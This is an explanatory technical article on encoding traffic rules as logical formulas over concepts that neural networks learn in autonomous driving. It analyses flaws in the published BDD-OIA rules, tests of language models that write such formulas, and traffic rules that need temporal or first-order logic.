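# Encoding traffic rules as logical constraints over learned concepts in autonomous driving, and where this fails

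## From camera image to permitted action: the basic idea

A self-driving car has to turn camera images into actions that traffic law allows. One way to do this is to divide the work between a neural network and a logical formula. The network first describes the scene as a list of true-or-false statements, called concepts, such as "the traffic light is red" or "a pedestrian is on the road". The formula, which engineers write from the traffic rules, then determines which driving actions those concepts permit. Researchers call the whole system a neuro-symbolic predictor because it joins a neural network to symbolic logic. Much of the testing uses BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam scenes from busy streets. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) annotated these scenes with the permitted actions and the reasons for them in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*.

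A dashcam image shows a crossing with a red light and nobody on the road. The rule is that if a pedestrian or a red light is present, the car must stop. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), uses this rule as its running example.

### The rule as a formula

Propositional logic works with whole statements and ignores their inner structure. Each basic statement gets a variable, which is either true or false. Five connectives build larger statements from smaller ones, with the standard definitions that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* sets out:

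- ¬A ("not A") is true when A is false.
- A ∧ B ("A and B") is true when both are true.
- A ∨ B ("A or B") is true when at least one is true, including when both are.
- A ⇒ B ("if A then B") is false only when A is true and B is false.
- A ⇔ B ("A if and only if B") is true when A and B are both true or both false.

In practice, most problems come from implication. A ⇒ B is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Logic*, 2023), so it is true whenever A is false. The formula red ⇒ stop is therefore true of every scene without a red light, whatever the car does.

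With three variables, *pedestrian*, *red* and *stop*, the crossing rule becomes

K = (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop

where K is the usual name for the rule formula. Choosing true or false for every variable gives an assignment. There are 2ⁿ assignments for n variables, so eight here, and a truth table lists them all.

| pedestrian | red | stop | pedestrian ∨ red | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | false | **true** |
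| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | **true** |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| true | false | true | true | **true** |
| true | true | false | true | false |
| true | true | true | true | **true** |

An assignment that makes a formula true is called a satisfying assignment, and a formula with at least one is satisfiable. K has four satisfying assignments, which pair each possible description of the scene with exactly one value of *stop*, so the concepts determine the action.

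With ⇒ in place of ⇔, the second row would also be true, and a car standing still on an empty road with no red light would comply. The equivalence rules this out, but it is a much stronger claim: it means that pedestrians and red lights are the only reasons to stop, which is not true of any real road. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) gives a fuller stop rule for BDD-OIA with six concepts: red light, green light, pedestrian, rider, vehicle ahead and clear path. Under that rule, the car may go only if the light is green or the path is clear, and the other four concepts are all false. Only three of the 64 possible combinations of concepts permit the car to go.

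### The two parts of the predictor

The formula refers to pedestrians and red lights, which must be identified from the camera's pixels. Nobody can write down by hand which pixel patterns amount to a pedestrian, so a neural network, called the concept extractor, has to learn them. It takes the image and returns a probability for each concept. The second part, the inference layer, combines those probabilities with K and returns a probability for each action.

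Marconato and colleagues give an example in which the concept extractor returns 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. If the inference layer follows the formula exactly and the concepts are independent of one another given the image, the rest is arithmetic. Three combinations of concepts lead to *stop*:

- red light and pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
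- pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

These add up to 0.92. The remaining combination, with neither present, has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and permits the car to go, so the model predicts *stop*. The probability of a green light has no effect because *green* does not occur in K. Some designs replace this exact sum with an approximation. Others use the formula only during training, and the finished network predicts both the concepts and the action from the image, with no inference layer between them.

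Most driving systems are built differently. The older method is a pipeline of separately engineered modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its classical form, in which the car works out its own position, detects and classifies the objects around it, forecasts their movements, plans a path, and operates the steering and brakes. Engineers can debug or replace each module on its own, but Xu and colleagues noted that the failure of one module can compromise the whole system. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers cannot realistically hand-code a rule for every rare situation.

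At the other extreme, end-to-end systems learn to map images to actions as a single task. Xu and colleagues gave the theoretical argument for them, which is that an intermediate decision can only lose information, so a system that makes none retains the most. They also listed drawbacks: these systems need large networks and datasets, and their behavior is hard to explain. The industry has moved toward end-to-end systems anyway. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

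Neuro-symbolic predictors and end-to-end systems are less distinct than they sound. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many current end-to-end systems keep structured intermediate descriptions of the scene, and that they count as end-to-end because their training is organised around the final driving behaviour. By that definition, a neuro-symbolic predictor is arguably end-to-end too, at least when its inference layer is differentiable, meaning that an error in the predicted action can be traced back through the logic to adjust the network. It differs from other end-to-end systems in having a middle stage made of named statements, followed by a last step that people wrote and can read.

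This middle stage is also the obvious one to criticize. In Understanding AI's article *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving. Waymo's model instead learns its own representation of each object. The objection is serious for any fixed list of concepts, because a fact missing from the list cannot affect the decision. It matters less if the formula rules out illegal actions and another component does the driving.

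Waymo's design is divided in a partly similar way. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects both the old collection of specialised modules and a single network that goes straight from pixels to steering, and describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company trains its model end to end, but the model also produces explicit objects and attributes, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) links to safety checks during driving. Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based and does not indicate that it is a propositional formula over concepts, so the design resembles the neuro-symbolic predictor but is not an example of it.

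### What the design is supposed to offer

An ordinary network can be accurate too, so accuracy is not the main advantage of this approach. Marconato and colleagues list three further benefits, the first of which is validity, meaning that the predicted actions comply with the formula. In the strictest designs, an action that contradicts the predicted concepts gets a probability of exactly zero. This guarantee comes from the inference layer, not from training, so it also holds for images unlike any in the training data. An ordinary network has to learn the rules from examples and may not learn them reliably. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned end to end had difficulty learning rules of this kind in a driving task.

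People can also inspect the reasons for a decision. If the car stops, a passenger or an investigator can look up which concepts were active and follow the formula from there. Readable concepts are of practical interest outside neuro-symbolic work for the same reason. MIT News's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) reports on a method from MIT and the self-driving company Motional for helping people anticipate errors, such as a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks an emergency vehicle. According to Motional, the method, CW-Net, can show concepts such as "Close to Cyclist" while the car drives. CW-Net feeds its concepts into a learned planner and contains no formula for traffic rules.

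The third benefit is that once a network can recognise pedestrians, engineers can reuse that concept in another formula without retraining the network. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an emergency rule that allows the car to proceed if there is an emergency and no pedestrian is on the street. Formal verification also relies on reuse. To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, an engineer needs a definition of "pedestrian" that applies to camera images, and the learned concept can supply one.

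Validity holds even if the network has learned the concepts badly, because the inference layer checks the action against the *predicted* concepts, whether or not those are correct. Inspection and reuse, however, become much less useful. An explanation that cites a red light is misleading if the car stopped for a pedestrian, and the emergency rule becomes dangerous if *pedestrian* stays false while someone is crossing.

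### What the training data leave open

Most neuro-symbolic predictors learn from images labeled only with an action, such as *stop* or *go*, because marking every pedestrian and red light in each image is expensive. The concepts that the extractor learns are therefore latent variables, meaning quantities inside the model that are not labeled in the training data.

The truth table shows how much an action label reveals about the concepts. For an image labelled *go*, only the combination of no pedestrian and no red light satisfies K, so the label determines both concepts. For an image labelled *stop*, three combinations satisfy K, and training rewards the network for raising their total probability, however it is split among them. In the earlier example, the concept extractor gave 0.9 to the red light and 0.2 to the pedestrian. Swapping the two numbers leaves the probability of *stop* at 0.92,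 so the label gives no reason to prefer one description of the scene over the other. The problem is worse with the six-concept rule, where a *stop* label is compatible with 61 of the 64 combinations.

An engineer chose the name of the variable *red*, but training on actions does not guarantee that the variable will track red lights. When a model predicts the right actions from wrongly learned concepts, researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

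### Three questions about compliance

A developer might report that such a car "complies with the traffic rules". How reassuring that is depends on three things, each of which can go wrong separately.

A formula may not state the intended rule. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen et al., 2026) uses (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward for the rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. The formula excludes only one of the eight possible combinations of truth values, in which the light is green, the road is clear and the car does not move forward. It allows the car to move forward when the light is not green, so it is too permissive if the intended rule was "go only on green". The paper also describes formulas that are too strict, which exclude some correct behaviour, and formulas that make both kinds of error. Data can expose some of these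 mistakes. The six-concept stop rule agrees with the annotated stop labels in 97.1% of scenes. In the remaining 3% or so, at least one of the formula, the concept annotations and the action label must be wrong.

An engineer can check whether a model's prediction satisfies the formula K without looking at the road, by substituting the predicted concepts and action into K and seeing whether it comes out true. Building K into the model's output can guarantee that its predictions satisfy K. A model that was only penalized for violations during training may still predict both a red light and permission to go for the same image.

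A prediction can satisfy the traffic rules and still be unsafe if the concepts don't match the scene. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a dark street with no traffic light, and the concept extractor returns 0.02 for *pedestrian* and 0.01 for *red*. The inference layer then gives *go* a probability of 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. The formula covers this case correctly and the prediction satisfies it, yet the car is permitted to drive at a person. Checking the prediction against K can't reveal the error, because that check takes the concepts as given. Someone has to compare the concepts with what was actually on the road.

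## Writing traffic rules as formulas over concepts

The rule formula is short, and any driver knows the rules behind it, so writing it can look like the easy part of building a neuro-symbolic predictor. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the concepts.
2. Write down the facts that connect concepts to each other, such as red ⇒ ¬green.
3. Write the rules that lead from concepts to action labels.
4. Convert the formula to conjunctive normal form, a standard layout that logic software can read.
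5. Check the formula against every scene that the concepts can describe.

The last step matters because a set of rules can fail as a whole even when each rule looks right, as happened with the rules published for BDD-OIA.

### The BDD-OIA rule set

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, wrote out rules for all four BDD-OIA actions. The dataset already supplied the 21 concepts, each a possible reason for or against an action. The table shortens some of their names.

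| Action | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Move forward | *green* (green light), *follow* (the car can follow the vehicle ahead), *clear* (clear road) | *red* (red light), *sign* (a traffic sign requires a stop), *car* (a vehicle blocks the way), *person*, *rider* (a cyclist), *other* (any other obstacle) |
| Turn left | *left_lane*, *left_green*, *left_follow* | *no_left_lane*, *left_obstacle*, *left_solid_line* |
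| Turn right | the same three for the right | the same three for the right |

The six reasons against moving forward are also the reasons to stop. A rule can use only the concepts on the list, which includes neither an amber light nor a separate red light for a turning lane.

Two facts connect the concepts for moving forward and stopping, with *obstacle* as an abbreviation for car ∨ person ∨ rider ∨ other:

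- red ⇒ ¬green
- clear ⇔ ¬obstacle

Three rules then lead to the actions:

- (green ∨ follow ∨ clear) ⇒ forward
- (red ∨ sign ∨ obstacle) ⇒ stop
- stop ⇒ ¬forward

For left turns, *can_turn* abbreviates left_lane ∨ left_green ∨ left_follow, and *cannot_turn* abbreviates no_left_lane ∨ left_obstacle ∨ left_solid_line. There is one rule, and right turns have a matching one:

- (can_turn ∧ ¬cannot_turn) ⇒ turn_left

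### Scenes with no valid action

The rules contradict each other on an empty road with a red light. There is no obstacle, so *clear* is true and the first action rule makes *forward* true. The red light makes *stop* true, but the third rule forbids *stop* and *forward* together, so no choice of action satisfies the formula. The same contradiction occurs when a pedestrian is on the road at a green light, because *green* requires *forward* and *person* requires *stop*.

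The nine concepts for moving forward and stopping are few enough to go through every case. The light can be red, green or neither, which makes three options. *Follow* and *sign* can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. The four obstacle concepts have 16 combinations, and each of them fixes the value of *clear*. The two facts therefore allow 3 × 4 × 16 = 192 descriptions of a scene, which fall into four groups:

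| Scene | Descriptions | Valid action under the printed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, no green light, no vehicle to follow | 60 | stop |
| Obstacle, with a green light or a vehicle to follow | 120 | none |
| No obstacle, no red light, no sign | 4 | forward |
| No obstacle, but a red light or a sign | 8 | none |

Only 64 of the 192 descriptions leave the car a valid action. This count weights all descriptions equally. Many would be rare in traffic, such as a scene with all four kinds of obstacle at once, but an empty road with a red light is common.

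The printed rules also imply red ⇒ obstacle, meaning that something blocks the road at every red light, which is not a sensible traffic rule. If the light is red, the car must stop, so *forward* is false. Then all three reasons to go must be false as well, including *clear*, and a road that is not clear has an obstacle on it.

A routine satisfiability check would not detect this, because the formula has many satisfying assignments. A useful test checks, for each possible combination of concept values, whether at least one action satisfies the formula.

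The flaw's effect on a working predictor would depend on the inference layer. Marconato and colleagues describe a layer that divides the probability evenly among the action combinations that K allows for a given set of concepts. K allows no action combination for a red light on an empty road, so the layer would have to divide by zero. If a design instead applies K to concepts and actions jointly, the correct description of the scene gets probability zero, and training on an image labelled *stop* would push the network to predict an obstacle that isn't there.

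### Letting any reason to stop win

The fault lies in the rule for moving forward, which ignores every reason against it. Bortolotti and colleagues use a version of the rules that avoids the problem:

- stop ⇔ (red ∨ sign ∨ obstacle)
- forward ⇔ (green ∨ follow ∨ clear) ∧ ¬(red ∨ sign ∨ obstacle)

Now any reason to stop overrides every reason to go. The 128 descriptions that had no valid action lead to *stop*, as 60 others already did. Each of the 192 descriptions therefore has exactly one valid action, which is *stop* for 188 and *forward* for 4.

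Other repairs work less well. Deleting stop ⇒ ¬forward would remove the contradiction, but the formula would then require the car to stop and move forward in the same scene. Changing the condition for *forward* to green ∧ clear would fix the case of a red light on an empty road. However, it would still conflict with *stop* at a green light with a stop sign, and it would no longer give any reason to drive on a clear road without traffic lights.

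Because of the override, *green* and *follow* never change the action in any of the 192 descriptions. A scene with no reason to stop has no obstacle, so the road is clear, and *clear* is already enough for *forward*. This is acceptable as a driving rule, since a car on a clear road with no red light and no sign may go with or without a green light. It is less convenient for training, because the action labels don't directly train the network to recognize a green light.

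### One-way rules and solid lines

The printed turning rule has a different fault: it does not stop the car from crossing a solid line, as it was meant to. Suppose a solid line separates the car's lane from a lane to its left. Then *cannot_turn* is true, so the condition can_turn ∧ ¬cannot_turn is false. An implication with a false condition is always true, so the formula holds whether *turn_left* is true or false.

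The six left-turn concepts have 64 combinations. The rule forces *turn_left* to be true in the seven that have at least one reason to turn and none against. The rule has no effect in the other 57, so the inference layer that divides probability evenly would give a left turn across a solid line a probability of 0.5.

Three formulas are easy to confuse here:

| Formula | Solid line on the left | Free lane on the left |
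|---|---|---|
| (can_turn ∧ ¬cannot_turn) ⇒ turn_left | either value allowed | *turn_left* must be true |
| turn_left ⇒ (can_turn ∧ ¬cannot_turn) | *turn_left* must be false | either value allowed |
| turn_left ⇔ (can_turn ∧ ¬cannot_turn) | *turn_left* must be false | *turn_left* must be true |

The mistake is natural because, in everyday speech, someone who says "you can turn left if the lane is free" usually means "only if" as well.

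A rule whose implication runs in only one direction is not always dangerous. The running example in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) is (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇒ stop, which at worst lets the car stop for no reason. For a cautious action such as stopping, safety depends on this implication from reasons to action. A risky action such as turning needs the reverse implication, from the action to its conditions, which the printed turning rule omits.

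### What the implementations do

There is good evidence that the code behind the 2023 paper behaves differently from the flawed rules printed in its appendix. Marconato and colleagues report 280 concept settings that lead to *stop*, counted from their implementation. The printed rules allow only 63, because they permit *stop* only when all three reasons to go are false, and the six reasons to stop have 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations in which at least one is true. The code must therefore count many scenes with reasons both to stop and to go as *stop*, as the override does.

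Their other counts also depart from the printed rules. The settings for moving forward and stopping add up to 288 instead of 192, and they include one in which no concept is true. The printed facts exclude that case, because a road without obstacles has to be clear. For each turning direction, they count seven settings as "turn" and the remaining 57 as "do not turn", as a two-way rule would.

The clearest case is ABLkit, an open-source toolkit for abductive learning, in which a program revises the network's predicted concepts until they fit the labelled action. Its BDD-OIA code finds the reasons to go and to stop, then sets *forward* to false if there is any reason to stop. It defines both turns by two-way rules, so a solid line blocks a turn. A comment in the code lists how many settings of all 21 concepts lead to each combination of actions. Dividing out the turning concepts gives 188 settings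 for *stop* and four for *forward*, the same counts as under the repaired rules.

The same comment shows a remaining gap. Of the 786,432 concept settings that the code accepts, 159,236 (about a fifth) lead to *stop* together with permission to turn left, right or both. The turning rules don't include the main traffic light or a pedestrian ahead, so a car that must stop at a red light can still have permission to turn left. Some of these combinations make sense where the law allows right turns on red, but *stop* then has to mean "do not drive straight on", which is narrower than its name suggests.

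If the network reports a red and a green light together, or a road that is both clear and blocked or neither, ABLkit treats the description as impossible and sets all four action labels to false, including *stop*. This affects 320 of the 512 combinations of the nine concepts. The repaired rules, applied without the two facts, give *stop* in 316 of those 320 cases. Stopping seems the better default for a car, because a network that predicts each concept separately can easily produce such a description. A red and a green light can also legitimately appear in one image when they apply to different lanes.

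Written explanations can also differ from the code. According to ABLkit's *BDD-OIA* documentation, a green light and a clear road together imply *forward*, but the code accepts either one. If an engineer rebuilt the rule from the documentation and treated it as the only way to permit *forward*, the car would never be permitted to go forward on a road without traffic lights.

The evidence on two other projects is less direct. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues state that they use the 2023 rules, and they reprint the one-way turning rule. They also took their implementations of three predictors unchanged from the earlier paper, and they cite BDD-OIA as a task in which the concepts determine the action, which is not true of the rule as printed. Their experiments probably ran on the corrected logic, but the printed rules alone are not enough to confirm this. Bortolotti, Marconato and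 colleagues (2024) introduced the rsbench suite in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* to test what concepts networks learn. The suite supplies the rules for each task as a machine-readable file. Its running example is again a one-way stop rule, but that example is simplified, so a user has to test the file to find out what the benchmark enforces.

### From rules to clauses

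These files store the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". To convert a rule, an engineer replaces A ⇒ B with ¬A ∨ B and then splits the result into clauses.

The repaired stop rule has two directions, which together give seven clauses. The direction from the reasons to the action splits into six short clauses: ¬red ∨ stop, ¬sign ∨ stop, and so on. The direction from the action to the reasons is a single clause, ¬stop ∨ red ∨ sign ∨ car ∨ person ∨ rider ∨ other.

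The rule for moving forward takes ten clauses:

- One requires a reason to go: ¬forward ∨ green ∨ follow ∨ clear.
- Six rule out moving forward when there is a reason to stop, for example ¬forward ∨ ¬red.
- Three grant permission when nothing stands in the way. The one for a green light is ¬green ∨ red ∨ sign ∨ car ∨ person ∨ rider ∨ other ∨ forward.

By the same method, each two-way turning rule takes seven clauses, which brings the total to 31 clauses over 25 variables (21 concepts and four actions). Bortolotti and colleagues report the same size for their BDD-OIA formula. They left out red ⇒ ¬green and the link between *clear* and *obstacle*, which would have raised the count above 31.

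The usual file format, DIMACS, replaces names with numbers, marks negation with a minus sign and ends each clause with a zero. If *red* is 4 and *stop* is 11, the clause ¬red ∨ stop becomes the line "-4 11 0". Hardly anyone can proofread a page of such lines, so they have to be checked systematically.

The concept names in printed rules are worth checking. The rules for BDD-OIA refer to *stop_sign*, but the concept list has *traffic_sign* and misspells *left* as *letf* in the name of the solid-line concept. The BEARS paper reprints the turning rule with *left_green_lane* in place of *left_green_light*. These errors will not mislead a human reader, but in code a misspelled name can create a new variable that has no connection to the network's output, and the rule that uses it then has no effect.

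The next check is that every possible description of a scene has at least one valid action, and exactly one if the rules are meant to determine the action. The full BDD-OIA formula has 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) assignments. It splits into three parts that share no variables, one for moving forward and stopping, one for turning left and one for turning right, so an engineer can test each part separately. That leaves 2,048 + 128 + 128 = 2,304 assignments, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second.

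A second, independent version of the rules helps catch errors in the conversion. Bortolotti and colleagues compared their compiled formulas with separate Python programs, checking every assignment for formulas with at most 2²⁰. This can show that the clauses match the program, but an engineer needs scenes with known answers to check that either matches the traffic rules. Three such scenes would have exposed all the contradictions and omissions in the printed rules that the override and the two-way turning rules repair: an empty road at a red light, a pedestrian at a green light, and a solid line beside a free lane.

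### Permission and obligation

Traffic law distinguishes what a driver may do from what a driver must do. A propositional variable does not record that difference, so the engineer has to decide what each action label means and use it consistently. In BDD-OIA the labels mark possible actions, and Bortolotti and colleagues write in their descriptions of the dataset that the car "can" move forward or turn but "must" stop. On this reading, *forward* is a permission and *stop* is an obligation, so the rule stop ⇒ ¬forward makes sense because a car that must stop may not drive on.

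Bortolotti and colleagues present (green ∧ clear) ⇒ forward as a rule about when the car can move forward, but they define *forward* as whether the car does so. This difference matters most at a green light. Suppose the road is clear, but the driver waits because a child at the kerb looks about to step out. If *forward* means "the car may move", the label is true and the driver has broken no rule, but if it means "the car moves", the label is false and the driver has violated the formula.

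Whether a rule describes permissions or actions also affects which data fit the formula. Recordings of what drivers did will include cars that waited at green lights, and under a rule about permissions those recordings are not evidence against *forward*. If they were used as labels, training would treat each car that waited as a counterexample.

Judging an actual manoeuvre requires another variable, such as *moving*, and another rule, moving ⇒ forward. The predictor then determines what the car may do, and a separate planner chooses among the permitted actions. Under these rules, a car that never moves always complies. If engineers also want to prevent it from blocking traffic, they have to add a rule requiring it to move under specified conditions.

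### Language models as authors of the formula

In October 2026, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could write these formulas instead of people, using a benchmark called Auto-NeSy-Bench. Its 18 tasks include two versions of BDD-OIA, the full one with 25 variables and a smaller one with 11 that covers only moving forward and stopping. For each task, the model receives a list of variables with their meanings and an English description of the rules, and must write a formula. If the output contains a syntax error, the model receives the error message and can try again.

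The benchmark scores a formula by its satisfying assignments, so equivalent formulas get the same score even if they are written differently. Precision is the share of the generated formula's satisfying assignments that also satisfy the reference formula. Recall is the share of the reference formula's satisfying assignments that also satisfy the generated formula, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. For formulas with more than 20 variables, a program estimates the counts.

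These measures show whether the human errors above make a rule too permissive or too strict. For left turns, the two-way rule accepts 64 of the 128 assignments. The printed one-way rule is too permissive because it accepts those 64 and another 57, which gives it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.53 and an F1 of 0.69. The printed rules for moving forward and stopping are too strict. They accept 64 assignments, while the repaired rules, with the same two facts added, accept 192. The printed rules therefore have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5.

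Bortolotti and colleagues consider recall especially important, because a predictor with a hard constraint can never output an assignment that its formula wrongly excludes. For someone who cares about traffic law, low precision is at least as worrying, because it means the formula allows violations, as happens with the solid-line error despite its perfect recall.

They tested 11 open-weight models, the largest with 117 billion parameters, so the results do not show what the strongest proprietary models can do. Five of them show the range, averaged over output formats and prompting styles, with the detailed version of each task description:

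| Model | Mean F1 | Outputs with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 3.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 0.655 | 14.4% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 30.6% |
| gemma3-27b | 0.040 | 55.6% |

Size clearly helps, but gemma3-27b did far worse than a model less than a third as large. Models also scored higher on average when they wrote the rules with CPMpy, a Python library for constraints (0.575), than when they wrote DIMACS clauses directly (0.364). Recall was generally higher than precision, which means the models tended to write formulas that were too permissive.

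In a further experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues ran three of the models, each in its best setup, and trained predictors with the resulting formulas. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, recovered both BDD-OIA formulas exactly. It produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were logically identical to the reference. One of the two exceptions was the other driving task, from the ROAD-R dataset.

The smaller models were erratic. The 32-billion-parameter olmo3-32b-think got the small BDD-OIA formula exactly right but returned a degenerate one for the full version, meaning one that is useless as a constraint, for example because nothing satisfies it. The 8-billion-parameter qwen3-8b recovered the full formula but produced nothing for the small one, which is part of it. Over all the tasks, olmo3-32b-think failed to deliver a usable formula in six of 18 cases and qwen3-8b in seven. Such failures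 are easy to notice, but a formula that compiles and is slightly too permissive is harder to catch.

Such a formula may not noticeably change the predictor's scores. On a path-finding task, two of the models wrote formulas with 1.75 times as many satisfying assignments as the reference. The predictors' accuracy hardly changed, and all their test predictions still satisfied the reference formula. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the network learns from the data to avoid the combinations that the formula should have excluded, but they limit this explanation to test data that resemble the training data. That limit is serious for a traffic rule, which is built in to cover scenes that the training data do not. On one pattern-recognition task, F1 fell by 0.09 with a formula logically identical to the reference, so small differences in score are weak evidence of whether a formula is correct.

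The BDD-OIA result is impressive as translation, but the task descriptions had already settled most of the difficult questions. The detailed description for BDD-OIA uses "if and only if" for every action, which rules out the one-way mistake. It permits moving forward "provided that there is no red light" and nothing blocks the way, which is the override. It lists the relevant concepts for each action and tells the model not to encode the facts about red and green lights or about clear roads. A model that added those two facts to the small version anyway would have had a recall of 0.375, even though both are reasonable statements about a road.

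Less detailed descriptions make the task harder. The less detailed BDD-OIA description of when to move forward lists only two conditions, permission to proceed and a clear road ahead, so the model has to infer which concepts count as permission. Across all models and tasks, using the less detailed descriptions lowered the mean F1 from 0.455 to 0.330.

Results on two older benchmarks show the same pattern. On SATBench, whose puzzles were generated from formulas, gpt-oss-120b reached an F1 of 0.963. On DCP-Bench-Open, which consists of scheduling problems and other puzzles in ordinary prose, it reached 0.324. A traffic code was not generated from a formula and has no list of variables, so whoever formalizes it, person or model, first has to decide which concepts it refers to, which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and whether each "may" is a permission or a condition.

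## Traffic rules that true-or-false formulas cannot state

Some traffic rules can't be translated faithfully into propositional formulas, even by someone who makes no mistakes. A propositional formula describes one moment, contains no numbers, and can't pick out one car among several, whereas traffic law has to refer to events over time, quantities, and particular cars. Traffic law also contains rules that override other rules, and standards that lawmakers left vague on purpose. An engineer can often encode such a rule by adding a concept such as *has_stopped*, but someone then has to decide what counts as a stop. That is a legal judgement, and the formula doesn't show how they made it.

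### Stopping before going

A driver at a German stop sign "must stop and give way", according to the translation used in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff. The closest BDD-OIA rule is sign ⇒ stop, which leaves out the order of events. This rule requires the car to stand still while the sign is in view, however long it has already waited. Once the car has rolled forward until the sign is out of view, the rule no longer applies, even if the car never stopped.

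The missing fact lies in the past, so a single image can't supply it. Adding a concept gives

(sign ∧ ¬has_stopped) ⇒ stop

which works as long as another part of the car sets *has_stopped* correctly and resets it before the next junction.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state the order directly. Its formulas describe a sequence of moments, with operators such as "always" and "until":

always(arrive ⇒ (¬enter until stopped))

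Here *arrive* is true only at the moment the car reaches the sign. From then on, the car must stay out of the junction until it has stopped. If the formula instead used *at_sign*, which stays true while the car is at the sign, it would forbid every departure, because "always" repeats the test at each moment, including the one when the car has finished waiting and starts to move.

LTL can put events in order but can't express how long they last, which is why *TR2MTL* (2024), a project that translates traffic rules with a language model, uses metric temporal logic instead. That language attaches time intervals to the operators. In it, the stop rule of Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reads, with shortened names:

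always((passing_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) ⇒ once(always[0, 3 s](line_in_front ∧ standstill)))

In words, a car that passes the stop line must have stood still behind it for three seconds at some earlier time. The richer language makes the order of events explicit, but an engineer still has to choose the duration, which the text of the sign doesn't give, and define standstill (here, at most 0.1 m/s) and being at the line (less than a metre away).

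### Keeping a distance that depends on speed

German law requires a driver to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely "even if it suddenly slows down or stops" (quoted in Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*). The necessary gap grows with speed, so a concept such as *close* doesn't capture the rule.

Propositional logic can approximate a following-distance rule by dividing speeds and gaps into bands. In *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, National Highways, which operates England's motorways, recommends a gap of at least two seconds. At speeds between 100 and 110 km/h, two seconds is 56 to 61 metres. A single clause for this band must either require 61 metres of every car or let the faster ones drive too close. Wet roads, where the gap should at least double, need another set of clauses, and icy roads, where it may have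 to be ten times as long, need a third.

The alternative is a single concept, *safe_gap*, that a program calculates from measurements. For German motorways, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, define the safe distance as

d_safe = v²/2a − v_f²/2a_f + v·t

where v is the speed of the following car, v_f the speed of the car in front, a and a_f their strongest braking, and t the reaction time. The formula takes the distance that the following car needs to brake, subtracts the distance that the car in front covers while braking, and adds the distance travelled before the follower reacts.

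With the chosen values (braking of 10 and 10.5 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds), two cars at 108 km/h need about 11 metres between them, while the two-second rule requires 60 metres. A formula that contains only *safe_gap* is the same under both definitions, although the first permits gaps that the second counts as dangerous.

Signal temporal logic (STL) brings the numbers into the formula:

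always(gap − d_safe > 0)

It can also grade a drive. The score for this formula is usually the minimum of gap − d_safe over the drive. A car whose smallest margin over the safe distance is four metres scores 4, and one that is two metres too close at its worst point scores −2. Graded scores are useful for learning because they distinguish small violations from large ones. Gressenbuch and Althoff, in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, fed real-valued versions of logical conditions into neural networks to predict when drivers on a motorway would break a rule.

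### Giving way to a particular car

At German junctions without priority signs or lights, traffic from the right has priority. Suppose the concept list contains *vehicle_on_right* and *vehicle_approaching*, and the rule is

(vehicle_on_right ∧ vehicle_approaching) ⇒ stop

The concepts "vehicle on the right" and "vehicle approaching" are both true if a van is parked on the right while a car approaches from the left. The autonomous car must then stop for the parked van. The formula cannot require that the vehicle on the right and the approaching vehicle be the same one.

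A combined concept, *vehicle_approaching_from_right*, handles this case. But the rule also depends on where each car is going, because two cars whose paths don't cross needn't wait for each other. Every further condition has to go into the same concept, until the network is in effect predicting "I must give way" and the formula adds nothing.

First-order logic has variables that stand for individual objects, so the rule needs only one line:

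∀x ((vehicle(x) ∧ from_right(x) ∧ paths_cross(x)) ⇒ give_way(x))

The symbol ∀x means "for every x". Its counterpart ∃y means "there is a y", and Saz, Xu and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, use both in a rule for pedestrians:

∀x ((vehicle(x) ∧ ∃y (pedestrian(y) ∧ in_intersection(x, y))) ⇒ stop(x))

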